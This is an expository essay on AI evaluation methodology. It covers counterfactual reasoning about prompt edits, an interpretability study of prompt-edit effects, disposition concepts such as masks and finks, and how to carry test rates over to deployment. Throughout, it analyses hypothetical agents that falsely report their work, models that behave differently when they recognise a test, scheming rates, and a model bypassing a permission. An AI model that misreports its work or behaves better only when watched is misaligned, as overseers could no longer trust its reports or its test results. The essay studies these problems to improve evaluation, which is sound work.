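The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Suppose an agent sometimes misreports its work, and its prompt sometimes contains a cue, such as the sentence "The client needs good news today". The lowest level is about association, such as whether the logs show more false reports in sessions with the cue. False reports might be more common there only because clients in a hurry also set harder tasks. The second level is about intervention, such as how the rate of false reports changes if an evaluator adds or removes the cue and leaves everything else alone. The highest level is about particular cases, such as whether the false report in a specific run with the cue would have been honest without it.

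An evaluator can answer the question about intervention by running the test repeatedly with and without the cue. Suppose the agent misreports in 40% of runs with the cue and 10% of runs without it, and there are enough runs to treat both rates as exact. Removing the cue then lowers the misreporting rate by 30 percentage points.

For the question about a particular run, imagine 1,000 runs, each with one fixed result if the prompt includes the cue and one if it doesn't. We know that 400 runs go wrong with the cue and 100 go wrong without it, but we don't know how many go wrong in both cases.

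| Result of the 1,000 runs | Largest overlap | Overlap expected by chance | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| False report with and without the cue | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| False report only with the cue | 300 | 360 | 400 |
| False report only without the cue | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Honest either way | 600 | 540 | 500 |
| Share of the 400 runs that would have been honest without the cue | 75% | 90% | 100% |

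Every column fits the measured rates exactly, so the chance that a given misreporting run would have been honest without the cue could be anywhere from 75% to 100%. More runs won't narrow this range. The lower limit is 1 − q/p, where p is the misreporting rate with the cue and q is the smaller rate without it.

The simple semantics gives 90%, because it treats the run without the cue as a fresh draw, and 90% of fresh draws are honest.

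The range can be much wider for the probability that a run that misreported without the cue would have been honest with it. None of the 100 such runs would have been honest in the column with the largest overlap, and all of them would have been in the column with no overlap, so the probability can be anything from 0% to 100%. Beckers uses a general version of this example to show that, if each run is assumed to have a fixed hidden answer to each prompt, a model's overall behaviour can leave such probabilities entirely open.

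This matters when a company investigates a single false report. From the rates of 40% and 10%, it can conclude that the cue raises the risk of false reports and that this one probably, but not certainly, would not have occurred without the cue.

### What shared random numbers add

Some researchers get a single answer by reusing the random numbers from the original run. In the simplest version, the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and uses it to pick the outcome. Suppose a number below 0.4 gives a false report with the cue, and a number below 0.1 gives one without it. If the software drew 0.25, the model misreported with the cue and would have been honest without it. Three quarters of the numbers below 0.4 lie above 0.1, so the model would have been honest without the cue in 75% of the runs where it misreported with the cue.

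But a programmer could equally have made the numbers above 0.9 produce false reports when the cue is absent. Both rates would stay the same, and the answer would become 100%.

Beckers discusses work by Chatzi and colleagues and by Ravfogel and colleagues that uses the Gumbel-max trick. This method adds a random number to each token's log probability and picks the token with the highest total. To find out what the model would have written if the prompt had been different, it recalculates the log probabilities for the edited prompt and reuses the same random numbers.

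The method adds an assumption called counterfactual stability, under which an edit can switch the result to another outcome only if it multiplies that outcome's probability by a larger factor than the actual outcome's. In the example, removing the cue multiplies the probability of an honest report by 1.5, from 60% to 90%, and the probability of a false report by 0.25, from 40% to 10%. So a run that was honest with the cue must stay honest without it. All 100 false reports without the cue must then come from the 400 runs that misreported with it. The other 300 of those runs, again 75%, would have been honest without the cue.

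The measured rates can't be used to test this assumption, since they fit every column of the table. Beckers illustrates how strong the assumption is with a model that picks a number from 1 to 1,000 with equal probability, whichever of two prompts it receives. If it picked 1 in response to one prompt, stability implies that it would certainly have picked 1 in response to the other. He accepts that preferring similar outcomes is useful for some purposes, such as comparing models with fewer runs. It is less suitable for explaining behaviour, where an evaluator looks for small edits that change the output a lot.

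He also doesn't think we should simply follow the random numbers a real system uses. If the seed depends on the time, the answer to "What if the prompt had been different?" changes when someone adds "and it had been Wednesday instead of Tuesday". Outsiders usually can't apply the method to commercial models, because it requires control over the sampling. The arithmetic above also treats a whole run as one choice, but a long report involves thousands. After the first token that differs, the reused numbers apply to a different text, and the two runs may soon have little in common.

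### Testing claims about edited prompts

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026), a paper by researchers from Anthropic and its fellows programme, reports a large set of experiments on the effects of prompt edits. It describes CHIVE, an automated procedure that looks for unexpected behaviour and then tests possible causes. CHIVE gives a model thousands of prompts, most from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each. A second model flags responses that seem odd and writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour. An investigating agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects 30 new responses to each version and compares how often the behaviour occurs. Finally, a judge model scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

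In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B model to explain a script with a function called randomNum, whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". Given the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's explanation gave 9 as the highest. This kind of mistake appeared in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it appeared in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names evidently caused most of the errors.

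An effect this large also lets us infer a good deal about single runs. If the two rates were exact, there would be at least a 96% chance that a given mistaken response would have been correct with the neutral names.

In another case the researchers picked out, a model made a kind of false report by inventing a file name to call a tool. Its system prompt required a response with "NO other text". When the agent removed that rule, the model replied that the file was missing.

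Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that a certain edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points, counted it as false if the change was at most 15, and excluded everything in between. Excluding the middle range is sensible with only 30 responses per prompt. If the true rate is 50% for both prompts, the difference between the measured rates has a standard deviation of about 13 points, so a measured change of 20 points could easily be due to chance.

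They also removed claims with vague causes and edits that changed several things at once. Each claim described only the intent of its edit, such as "change the athlete to a musician", which can be carried out in many ways. An agent therefore redid each edit from the description, and about 90% of the claims held up. In the rest, the description covered several situations and the behaviour wasn't the same in all of them. Claims about behaviour "in deployment" have the same problem on a larger scale. For Gemma, 1,408 investigations yielded 4,433 claims, of which 1,294 remained after the filters and a step that balanced true and false claims.

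The procedure only investigates behaviours that occur in at least 30% of responses, and the invented agent's false reports are far rarer. If they occur in 0.75% of runs, a batch of 30 runs would contain none about 80% of the time. An evaluator would need roughly 6,000 runs on each version of the prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting an edit that halves the rate, at the usual 5% significance level.

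### Predicting the result without running it

Karvonen and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether interpretability tools, which examine a network's internals, help predict the effects of edits. They gave a predictor model a transcript and a claim and asked how likely the claim was to be true. Some predictors could also use a tool that reads activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes text. Among these tools, the activation oracle answers questions about the activations, the natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and the sparse autoencoder breaks them down into labelled features.

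The table gives the results for claims about Gemma. The score is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
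| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any predictor's score, and two clearly lowered Gemini's. The outcome was the same with a second target model, different numbers of tool calls and an overnight automated search for better instructions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour but almost never stated that one caused the other. Among 479 claims about edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated the causal link in only 3.

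Asking the model itself was no better. When the researchers showed the small model Qwen3-8B its own answer to a prompt with a planted hint and asked whether it would have answered differently without the hint, it nearly always said yes, whether or not that was true. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B nearly always said no. Training on CHIVE's results improved both models considerably. But in a separate test, two small models were trained on the same data about one of them, and the other predicted that model's behaviour as well as the model itself did. The researchers found no sign that a model has special access to the causes of its own behaviour.

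Anyone who can run the target model doesn't need such predictions, because they can make the edit and count the results. The tools matter more when no clean edit is available, and developers use them for such cases in system cards. In a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a claim that a model viewed its bypass of a permission as legitimate. The claim describes a belief, but it reassures readers only because it suggests the counterfactual that the model would not have bypassed the permission if it had thought this was wrong. The researchers conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only "suggestive evidence" for now.

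They note that their test cases were mostly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories, and that the tools may work better on more sophisticated behaviour. But failure on simple cases with checkable answers is a poor sign for harder cases, such as telling whether a model behaved well because it recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested. An evaluator can delete an obvious clue from the prompt and run the model again, but the model may still recognise the test from something else, and the edit may also change the task.

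## Capabilities and propensities as dispositions

Rerunning a model with an edited prompt tests one counterfactual at a time, but evaluation reports often make broader claims. "The agent is honest about its work" covers countless situations, most of which will never arise, and describes a lasting property that the agent has even when nobody is using it. Philosophers call such properties dispositions. Their usual example is fragility. A glass sitting untouched in a cupboard is fragile because it would break if struck.

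Voudouris and colleagues treat capabilities and propensities as dispositions. They argue that evaluators should measure these dispositions as one would measure fragility, by finding the force at which an object breaks.

### From a score to a response function

They describe a disposition by the function

p(v | π, θ).

The expression gives the probability of behaviour v, where π stands for the features of the context that influence the behaviour and θ stands for the properties of the system. To measure the disposition, an evaluator keeps the system the same, varies π and records how the probability changes. For a capability, π covers the demands of the task, and for a propensity it covers the incentives.

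Suppose the invented agent's 3 false reports in 400 runs all came from the 20 tasks in which the project's tests were too broken to run. The average of 0.75% then combines two very different rates, 15% on those 20 tasks and 0% on the other 380. These two rates form a crude response function, with one feature of the context and two settings.

The example also shows that demands and incentives can be hard to separate. Broken tests make the task harder and give the agent an incentive not to report the problem.

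Before measuring anything, the evaluator has to decide whether the subject is the bare model, the model with its prompts and filters, or the whole product. Voudouris and colleagues then set three requirements:

1. Propose which features of the context make the behaviour more or less likely.
2. Define and measure those features independently of how the system performs.
3. Vary the features systematically, with repeated runs, and map how the probability of the behaviour changes.

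Measuring the features independently of model performance avoids circular reasoning. If an evaluator calls a problem hard because models fail it, its difficulty can't explain why they fail. Many uses of item response theory have the same circularity. This statistical method from educational testing estimates both question difficulty and test-taker ability from a single table of right and wrong answers. Adding other models to the comparison can therefore change a model's estimated ability, even though the model itself is the same.

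Evidence that a feature of the context changes the behaviour is enough, since none of the requirements involves explaining the behaviour from inside the network. The poor results of interpretability tools in the experiments on prompt edits are therefore not an obstacle.

Voudouris and colleagues illustrate the method with two thought experiments, without data. In the one on arithmetic, an evaluator would write problems with known numbers of steps, digits and carries, and plot the success rate against each. Success might decline gradually as the numbers get longer, or collapse beyond a certain number of steps. The evaluator could then report the highest number of steps at which the system still usually succeeds.

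To test honesty under pressure, the evaluator would vary how much moral justification the user gives for the request, how urgent or vulnerable the user seems, and whether anything suggests that someone is monitoring the conversation. The evaluator would then record whether the system gives advice it is not allowed to give. Giving such advice is closer to rule-breaking than to dishonesty, because a system can do it while telling the truth. Calling the measured behaviour "honesty" could therefore mislead readers, even if the evaluator mapped the response function perfectly.

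### What averages and successful attacks leave out

The usual ways of testing models don't meet these requirements. Voudouris and colleagues illustrate the problem with benchmark averages by imagining measuring the temperature of a cup of tea with eight improvised indicators, including a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. If five of the eight react, the tea has a "temperature" of 62.5%. Hotter tea would score higher, but the score depends on which indicators happened to be available, and it gives no basis for measuring temperatures outside the range they can register.

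Benchmarks often have similar weaknesses. The paper cites a review of 445 benchmarks, which found that nearly half were meant to measure something with a contested definition or no definition. Over a quarter relied on convenience samples of tasks, and fewer than one in six used statistical tests to support their comparisons.

In red-teaming, testers choose prompts that they expect to provoke harmful behaviour, so the results don't show how readily the system behaves harmfully without such provocation.

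Some tasks are also too dangerous to run. For these, Voudouris and colleagues suggest measuring the response function on harmless tasks that share the relevant features, then extrapolating, as engineers estimate a material's strength without breaking it. But engineers have well-tested theories of materials, while Voudouris and colleagues concede that AI has no mature theory of which features matter. An extrapolation to weapons research, for example, would therefore be a hypothesis that nobody could safely test.

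Their criticism of averages is too sweeping for forecasting. If the test tasks were a random sample of the tasks customers will bring, the average score would be the right basis for predicting overall performance on those tasks, whatever caused the failures. The average becomes misleading when the mix of tasks changes, and then the evaluator needs to know which features of a task affect performance.

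### What a model can do if it tries

A low score can mean that a model can't do a task, or that it can but did something else, such as refusing. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) separates these cases by defining a capability, roughly, as something a model would reliably succeed at if it "tried".

They don't assume that models have intentions. A model counts as trying to add two numbers if adding them is the best explanation of its output. The test they propose has two parts:

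- The output changes when the evaluator changes something that matters to the task, for instance by replacing 23 + 34 with 24 + 34.
- The output stays the same when the change doesn't matter, for instance when the evaluator asks for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead.

Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model would also answer 57 if asked for 24 + 34, so it wasn't adding. If the user had instead told the model to answer with a random number between 50 and 60, it might still have said 57 by luck. That answer would fail the other part of the test, because a harmless rewording of the question could produce a different number.

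To evaluate a capability, the evaluator asks the model many questions in several set-ups, with different prompts or sampling settings. The evaluator discards outputs that were not attempts and counts the successes among the rest. The model has the capability if it succeeds reliably in at least one set-up.

If a model refuses 80 of 100 chemistry questions and gets 18 of the other 20 right, an ordinary benchmark would score it at 18%, even though it succeeded in 90% of its attempts. The 90% figure may also mislead, because 20 attempts are few and the model may have refused the hardest questions. Harding and Sharadin warn against relying on a model's successes if it attempts only a narrow range of questions.

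This changes what evaluators can conclude from failed elicitation, an unsuccessful search for prompts and settings that bring out a capability. If the model refuses all 100 questions, the evaluator has learned a good deal about its propensity to refuse and almost nothing about its knowledge of chemistry. If it attempts them all and fails, the result is evidence that it lacks the capability, but only in the set-ups the evaluator tried.

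Harding and Sharadin think that training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly reduces how often it tries to carry them out, and leaves its success rate when it tries largely unchanged. Certain prompts, or a little further training, can undo the refusals. Harding and Sharadin treat the retrained model as a new model. But if a little training is enough to produce the behaviour, that is indirect evidence that the original model already had the capability.

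Perfect refusal training is a problem for this account. A model that never tried a task, whatever the prompt, would seem to have lost the capability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge this and suggest asking instead whether the model would succeed by trying something it is at all likely to do.

Harding and Sharadin's test for trying can also mistake deliberate failure for inability. A model that always added 1 to the correct sum would pass both parts of the test, since its answers would change with the numbers but stay the same when the question was reworded. The evaluator would conclude that the model was trying but was bad at arithmetic. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour can't always reveal what an output is directed at, and that evaluators may have to look inside the model.

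How reliable the successes must be depends on the purpose. Mandelkern (2023) argues in *Chance, Ability, and Control* that ability doesn't require control. In his example, a five-year-old throws a dart wildly and might hit the bullseye by luck. Many philosophers hold that a lucky hit would not show that she was able to do it, because she had no control over the throw. His example concerns a single throw, whereas Harding and Sharadin analyse general abilities, for which one lucky hit is poor evidence. Even so, they allow that for some harmful capabilities a single success may be cause for concern. If a model completes a cyberattack in one attempt out of 50, an attacker who can easily repeat the attempt has little need for the model to be reliable.

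### Masks, finks and mimics

Both accounts draw on the older "simple conditional analysis" of dispositions, which holds that a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if and only if it would respond that way when exposed to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) names Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine as supporters, and describes the counterexamples that led many later philosophers to revise or abandon the analysis. Each counterexample has a counterpart in AI, where what the model would do differs from what the system would do.

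A fragile glass in thick packing wouldn't break if someone struck it, but it is still fragile. Mark Johnston called whatever blocks the response, here the packing, a mask. Kroll's *Teleological Dispositions* retells Alexander Bird's example of a poison that doesn't kill because its victim takes the antidote.

An output filter can mask a model's disposition. Suppose a model writes instructions for making a toxin whenever someone asks for them, but the system it runs in has a filter that stops every such answer before it reaches the user. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the model keeps its general ability but lacks a "deployment-specific" one. A customer who can use only the filtered product will care mainly about the system, but a regulator who fears that someone will steal the weights has to ask about the model itself, because the thief would run it without the filter.

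C. B. Martin's counterexample uses a device he called an electro-fink. In the passage quoted in Hájek's *Minkish dispositions*, the device is attached to a dead wire and makes it live for exactly as long as a conductor touches it. So the wire would conduct electricity if a conductor touched it, even though the untouched wire is dead and has no such disposition. The device can also run in reverse, so that a live wire goes dead on contact.

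The AI counterpart is software that changes the system in response to the input that would reveal the behaviour. Suppose a product normally runs on model A, which answers questions about toxins, but a router sends any conversation that mentions toxins to a more cautious model B. The system would not answer such a question, even though A would, because the router switches to B before A can respond. A router can also give the system abilities that its usual model lacks, for example by passing difficult mathematics to a stronger model.

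David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, revised the analysis to deal with finks. Roughly, he proposed that a thing has the disposition if it has some intrinsic property that, together with the stimulus, would cause the response, provided the thing kept that property for long enough. For a model, the obvious property is its weights. An evaluator can actually keep the weights in place by switching off the router and putting the question to model A.

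Lewis also asks who or what a disposition belongs to. In his example, Willie is weak and peaceful, but he is dangerous to bother because he has a very big brother who is neither weak nor peaceful. The disposition that protects Willie belongs to his brother. Similarly, if a model complies with every harmful request and a filter catches the answers, the product may be safe, but a report shouldn't attribute that safety to the model.

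In a mimic case, an object gives the response without having the disposition. Lewis describes a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when someone strikes it. A man who hates styrofoam hears the sound, comes over and tears the dish apart. The dish would end up broken if someone struck it, even though it is not fragile.

A prompt that scripts a behaviour can make a model appear to have a propensity for it. Suppose a tester instructs an agent to play a dishonest contractor and to write that every test passed. The false report shows that the system would misreport with that prompt, but not that the model would misreport without those instructions. To find out whether it would, the tester has to remove the instructions and repeat the task.

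Scripted behaviour may still matter, since following such a script is itself a disposition and real users may write one. Lewis makes a related point about HIV, which we rightly call lethal even though it kills indirectly, by weakening the body's defences against other infections. A scripted false report is therefore good evidence about how easily someone could misuse the agent, but poor evidence about how honest the agent is in ordinary work.

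Some philosophers still defend the simple analysis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen deny that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck. They hold that it has only the disposition to break when struck without the packing. Lewis suspected that the choice between talking of masks and adding such conditions might be only a matter of book-keeping. Evaluators can adopt either style as long as they state the conditions, because a claim such as "With the output filter off, the model wrote the instructions in 90 of 100 runs" is clear whichever side is right.

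### Do models have stable dispositions?

A new answer format or a slight rewording can noticeably change a model's score. One possible interpretation is that the model has no mathematical ability or honesty to measure and only reacts to particular wordings.

The natural reply is that the disposition is the whole response function, including those reactions. A glass that survives a tap and breaks under a hammer is equally fragile in both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an electron, whose charge stays constant while the force on it varies with its distance from another charge. A model's weights also stay the same from one prompt to the next, so if the rest of the system does too, the model's varied answers all belong to one response function.

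That answers the objection in principle, but it establishes little, because every program has a response function. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks each token at random, with all tokens equally likely. UNIFORM has a perfectly stable response function but can do almost nothing.

Evaluators need a response function that is simple enough to estimate and describe. If ten features of the context can each be present or absent, there are 1,024 combinations, and testing each one 30 times takes 30,720 runs. Far fewer runs are enough if each feature has the same effect regardless of the others, but evaluators need to test that assumption too.

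Rewording the prompts in ways that shouldn't matter is a useful check. Suppose an evaluator gives two agents tasks with broken tests, wording the prompt five ways and running each version 100 times. The table shows how often each agent makes a false report.

| Wording | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 0% |
| 2 | 14% | 0% |
| 3 | 15% | 5% |
| 4 | 16% | 10% |
| 5 | 17% | 60% |
| Average | 15% | 15% |

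The small differences for agent A could easily be due to chance, so "about 15% when the tests are broken" is a fair description of it. The same description would be misleading for agent B, whose behaviour depends heavily on something in the wording that the evaluator hasn't identified. Agent B also has a response function, but the evaluator doesn't yet know enough about it to predict how the agent will respond to a sixth wording.

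Everyday words such as "honest" suggest a stability that few tests establish. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, argues that showing a model is aligned with human values requires evidence that its dispositions remain stable under disturbances, unfamiliar inputs and changing incentives, not just outputs that evaluators approve of. A response function can record such stability, but only over the range of contexts tested.

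### What a disposition adds to a forecast

A response function lets a developer adjust a forecast when the work changes. In the invented evaluation, 5% of the tasks had broken tests, and the model gave false reports on 15% of those, or 0.75% of all tasks. If 30% of a customer's tasks had broken tests, the same disposition would lead to false reports on 4.5% of all the customer's tasks. The developer could warn that customer before the work began and say which change in the work would make the original forecast fail.

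The 400 runs alone don't provide enough data for such a forecast. With 3 false reports in 20 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 3% to 38%. The customer's overall rate could therefore be from about 1% to 11%, even assuming the agent never misreports when the tests work.

Broken tests may not be the cause, because those 20 projects may also have been the oldest and worst documented. To find out, the evaluator can repair the tests in the 20 projects, break them in some of the other 380 and run the agent again. The evaluator also has to check that the customer will use the same system, because a new filter, router or system prompt could mask or change the behaviour.

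The forecast also depends on how often each kind of case will occur. On David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. A glass can then be fragile even if packing would keep it from breaking in some of them. But there are infinitely many possible cases, so it is hard to define a proportion of them. An evaluator can avoid this difficulty by specifying a deployment and weighting each kind of case by how often it occurs there, but that requires data about the deployment as well as the test.

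## Carrying a measured rate from the test to deployment

The invented agent made false reports in 3 of 400 test tasks, or 0.75%. Anyone who uses this result to forecast a rate of about 0.75% in customers' work relies on five premises:

1. Customers will use the same system that the evaluator tested.
2. The scoring rule detects the behaviour that the forecast names.
3. The test includes every kind of case that matters in deployment.
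4. The evaluator knows how often each kind of case will occur in deployment.
5. The model responds to each kind of case in deployment as it did in the test.

If all five conditions hold, the evaluator can calculate the deployment rate from the test results, subject only to sampling error. That error is large here, because 3 false reports in 400 independent tasks give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.15% to 2.2%.

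Each premise can fail while the others hold. A developer who adds a filter before release changes the system. A scoring rule that also counts honest mistakes measures something broader than false reports. If no test task takes longer than an hour, the results don't show how the model behaves in sessions that last all day. The developer may misjudge who its customers will be. The model may also work more carefully when something in a task suggests that it is a test.

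The premises also depend on how finely the evaluator divides the cases. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a model may refuse a harmful request as worded in a benchmark but comply when an attacker translates it, encodes it or puts it in the past tense. "Harmful requests" is then too broad a category, because the measured rate holds for only some of the requests in it.

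### Weighting each kind of case

If D is the deployment rate, then

D = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ.

Each r is the behaviour rate the evaluator measured for one kind of case, and the w beside it is that kind's share of deployment cases. The shares add up to 1. A test's overall average uses the same formula, but its weights are the shares the evaluator chose for the test.

Suppose half the prompts in a test are ordinary and half are adversarial, meaning that someone wrote them to provoke misbehaviour. The model misbehaves on 0.1% of the ordinary prompts and 10% of the adversarial ones, so its overall misbehaviour rate in the test is 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.05%. If only 0.1% of the prompts in deployment are adversarial, the deployment rate is 0.999 × 0.1% + 0.001 × 10%, or about 0.11%. Used as a forecast for deployment, the test rate would be about 46 times too high.

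The table shows how the result depends on each number.

| Case | Adversarial share | Rate on ordinary prompts | Rate on adversarial prompts | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test | 50% | 0.1% | 10% | 5.05% |
| Deployment, with the test's rates | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.11% |
| Higher ordinary rate in real use | 0.1% | 0.4% | 10% | 0.41% |
| Higher adversarial rate in real use | 0.1% | 0.1% | 20% | 0.12% |
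| More attackers | 1% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.20% |

Doubling the adversarial rate barely changes the forecast, but a rise of 0.3 percentage points in the ordinary rate almost quadruples it. The ordinary rate is also harder to measure. With 1,000 ordinary prompts, an evaluator would expect to see one case of misbehaviour, a result compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 0.56%. To improve this forecast, the evaluator should run more ordinary prompts, even though adversarial ones produce more interesting failures.

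The adversarial cases may still matter more to a safety team. In 10 million prompts, the model would misbehave about 10,000 times on ordinary prompts and 1,000 times on adversarial ones. If the ordinary failures are rude answers and the adversarial ones are working instructions for a weapon, a single overall rate summarizes the danger poorly, and the report should give separate rates for ordinary and adversarial prompts.

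*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends that evaluators routinely report weighted scores for a small number of standard deployment settings. For MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, that would mean weighting each subject by how often users ask about it. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) gives the conditions for such a score mathematically. Every kind of case that occurs in deployment must have some chance of appearing in the test, and the distribution of outcomes within each kind must be the same in both places. Statisticians call this assumption covariate shift, meaning that only the mix of cases changes between test and deployment.

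The weights are a forecast of how people will use the model. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) warns that writing down a distribution of user inputs does not establish that future users will follow it, and that past conversations alone can't identify the process that generates later ones. Attackers are especially hard to predict because they learn. If a prompt that defeats the model's training appears on a popular forum, both the share of inputs that are adversarial and the model's failure rate on them may rise within days.

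Data on real use are also one-sided. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The comparison confirms that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, which they were never meant to do. It doesn't show how well they represent real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

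### Transportability

Other sciences have the same problem. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, ask when researchers may apply the result of an experiment in one population to another population in which they can only observe. They call this "transportability". In their main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and estimate a treatment's effect at each age. They then want to know its overall effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the answer is

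P′(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P′(z).

The sum runs over the age groups z. The prime marks New York, y is the outcome, and do(x) means the researchers assign treatment x instead of letting people choose it. The formula weights the Los Angeles result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population. Replacing age groups with kinds of case gives the weighting formula for the deployment rate.

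Demographers have reweighted figures like this for over a century. Pearl and Bareinboim analyze when doing so is justified. In their second example, it isn't, because the researchers recorded each person's language skills but not their age. Language skills don't affect how people respond to the treatment, but they are associated with age, which does. A New Yorker and an Angeleno with equal language skills may differ in age and so respond differently, which is why the formula fails if z stands for language skills.

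Evaluators can easily make this mistake. Suppose again that the invented agent makes false reports only when a project's tests are broken, but that the evaluator recorded only each project's age. The 40 oldest projects in the test included all 20 with broken tests, and the agent made false reports on 3 of those 20. Its rate was therefore 15% on projects with broken tests and 7.5% on old projects. The evaluator would forecast a rate of 7.5% for a bank whose projects are all old. But if the bank maintains its tests well, and only 4% of its projects have broken ones, the real rate is 15% of 4%, or 0.6%.

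Reweighting is sometimes wrong. If the two cities have the same age distribution but New Yorkers acquire language skills earlier, the average effect from Los Angeles applies to New York unchanged. The recorded data can't distinguish this case from one where New Yorkers are older. Researchers have to know why the populations differ, so Pearl and Bareinboim call transportability a causal rather than a statistical notion.

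Researchers can draw their assumptions about how two populations differ as "selection diagrams", in which arrows connect causes to effects and an extra node points to anything whose mechanism may differ between the populations. If no such node points to the outcome, the researchers are assuming that people who are alike in the relevant respects respond alike in both populations. In an AI evaluation, if the only such node points to the mix of tasks, an evaluator who knows the new mix can reweight the test results to match it. Reweighting is not enough if a node points directly to the model's behaviour.

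When the treatment changes z, the weights must be the frequencies of z under the treatment. This is a problem for developers who take their weights from conversations with an older model. If the new agent asks fewer questions before it starts work, more of its sessions may go ahead on a misunderstanding, and weights taken from the old logs would be too low for those sessions. Even deployment simulation normally replays openings that an earlier model helped to produce.

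Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer to list threats to a result rather than the assumptions that would justify using it elsewhere, because listing threats looks prudent while stating assumptions invites criticism. "These results may not generalise" is one such threat. A statement such as "The forecast assumes that the agent misreports as often on customers' projects with broken tests as it did on ours" is more useful to developers, who can check it against their logs.

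### The evaluation differential

The premise that the model responds alike in both places needs a measurement of its own. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, propose one. An evaluator gives the model the same tasks in test-like contexts and in deployment-like contexts, where the context includes the system prompt, the tools, the format of the request and any other cues around the task. The evaluation differential is

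ED = P(test) − P(deployment),

the behaviour rate in the test-like contexts minus the rate in the deployment-like ones. If an agent misreports 1% of the tasks in test-like contexts and 4% of the same tasks in deployment-like contexts, the differential is −3 percentage points. For harmful behaviour, a negative differential means that the test makes the model look safer than it is.

Each behaviour has its own differential, so a model might be equally honest in both contexts but refuse more requests in tests. The definition doesn't depend on why the behaviour differs. Models sometimes recognise tests, but a different request format could have the same effect without the model recognising anything. The scorer must give the same response the same score in both contexts, or stricter scoring in one would look like a change in behaviour.

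Reweighting can't remove a differential. In the example with ordinary and adversarial prompts, the model misbehaved on 0.1% of ordinary prompts in the test, and the table included a hypothetical rate of 0.4% in real use. If the prompts in the two settings are comparable, the differential is −0.3 percentage points. To correct the forecast, the evaluator has to subtract the differential from the measured rate for each kind of case before applying the weights.

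Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an averaged score doesn't determine the differential, however many runs the evaluator performs. In their example, an evaluator draws half of the contexts from the test-like set and half from the deployment-like set, then reports only the average. One model shows the behaviour every time in test-like contexts and never in deployment-like ones. Another shows it half the time in both. Both models average 50%, but the differential is 100 points for the first and 0 for the second.

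When a model's average rate across test-like and deployment-like contexts is close to 0% or 100%, the rates in the two kinds of context can't differ by much. If the average over an equal mix is 1%, the two rates add up to 2%, so the deployment-like rate can't be above 2%. This only works if the evaluator included deployment-like contexts in a known proportion. A test made up entirely of test-like contexts doesn't limit the deployment-like rate. An evaluator who has results for both kinds of context can show the difference by reporting the two rates separately.

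A claim about deployment may be false even when the rate measured in the test is well below the claimed limit. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, a model schemes (roughly, covertly pursues aims that the developer would not approve of) in 5% of test runs, and the developer claims that the rate in deployment is at most 10%. If the differential is −20 points, the deployment rate is 5% + 20% = 25%, and the claim is false. Any differential below −5 points would put the deployment rate above 10%.

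The −20-point differential is an assumption, and an evaluator would have to measure it by repeating the tasks in realistic contexts. If a task has no realistic counterpart, nobody can estimate the differential, and the result supports a claim only about the test conditions.

### What zero observed cases support

An evaluator who sees no misbehaviour can still calculate a 95% upper bound on its rate. If a system misbehaves with probability p in each run, independently of the other runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 0.3% for 1,000 runs.

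Doctors use a shortcut for this calculation. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, and n is above 30, the upper limit of its risk is about 3/n (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*). A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a death therefore can't rule out a death rate of 6%.

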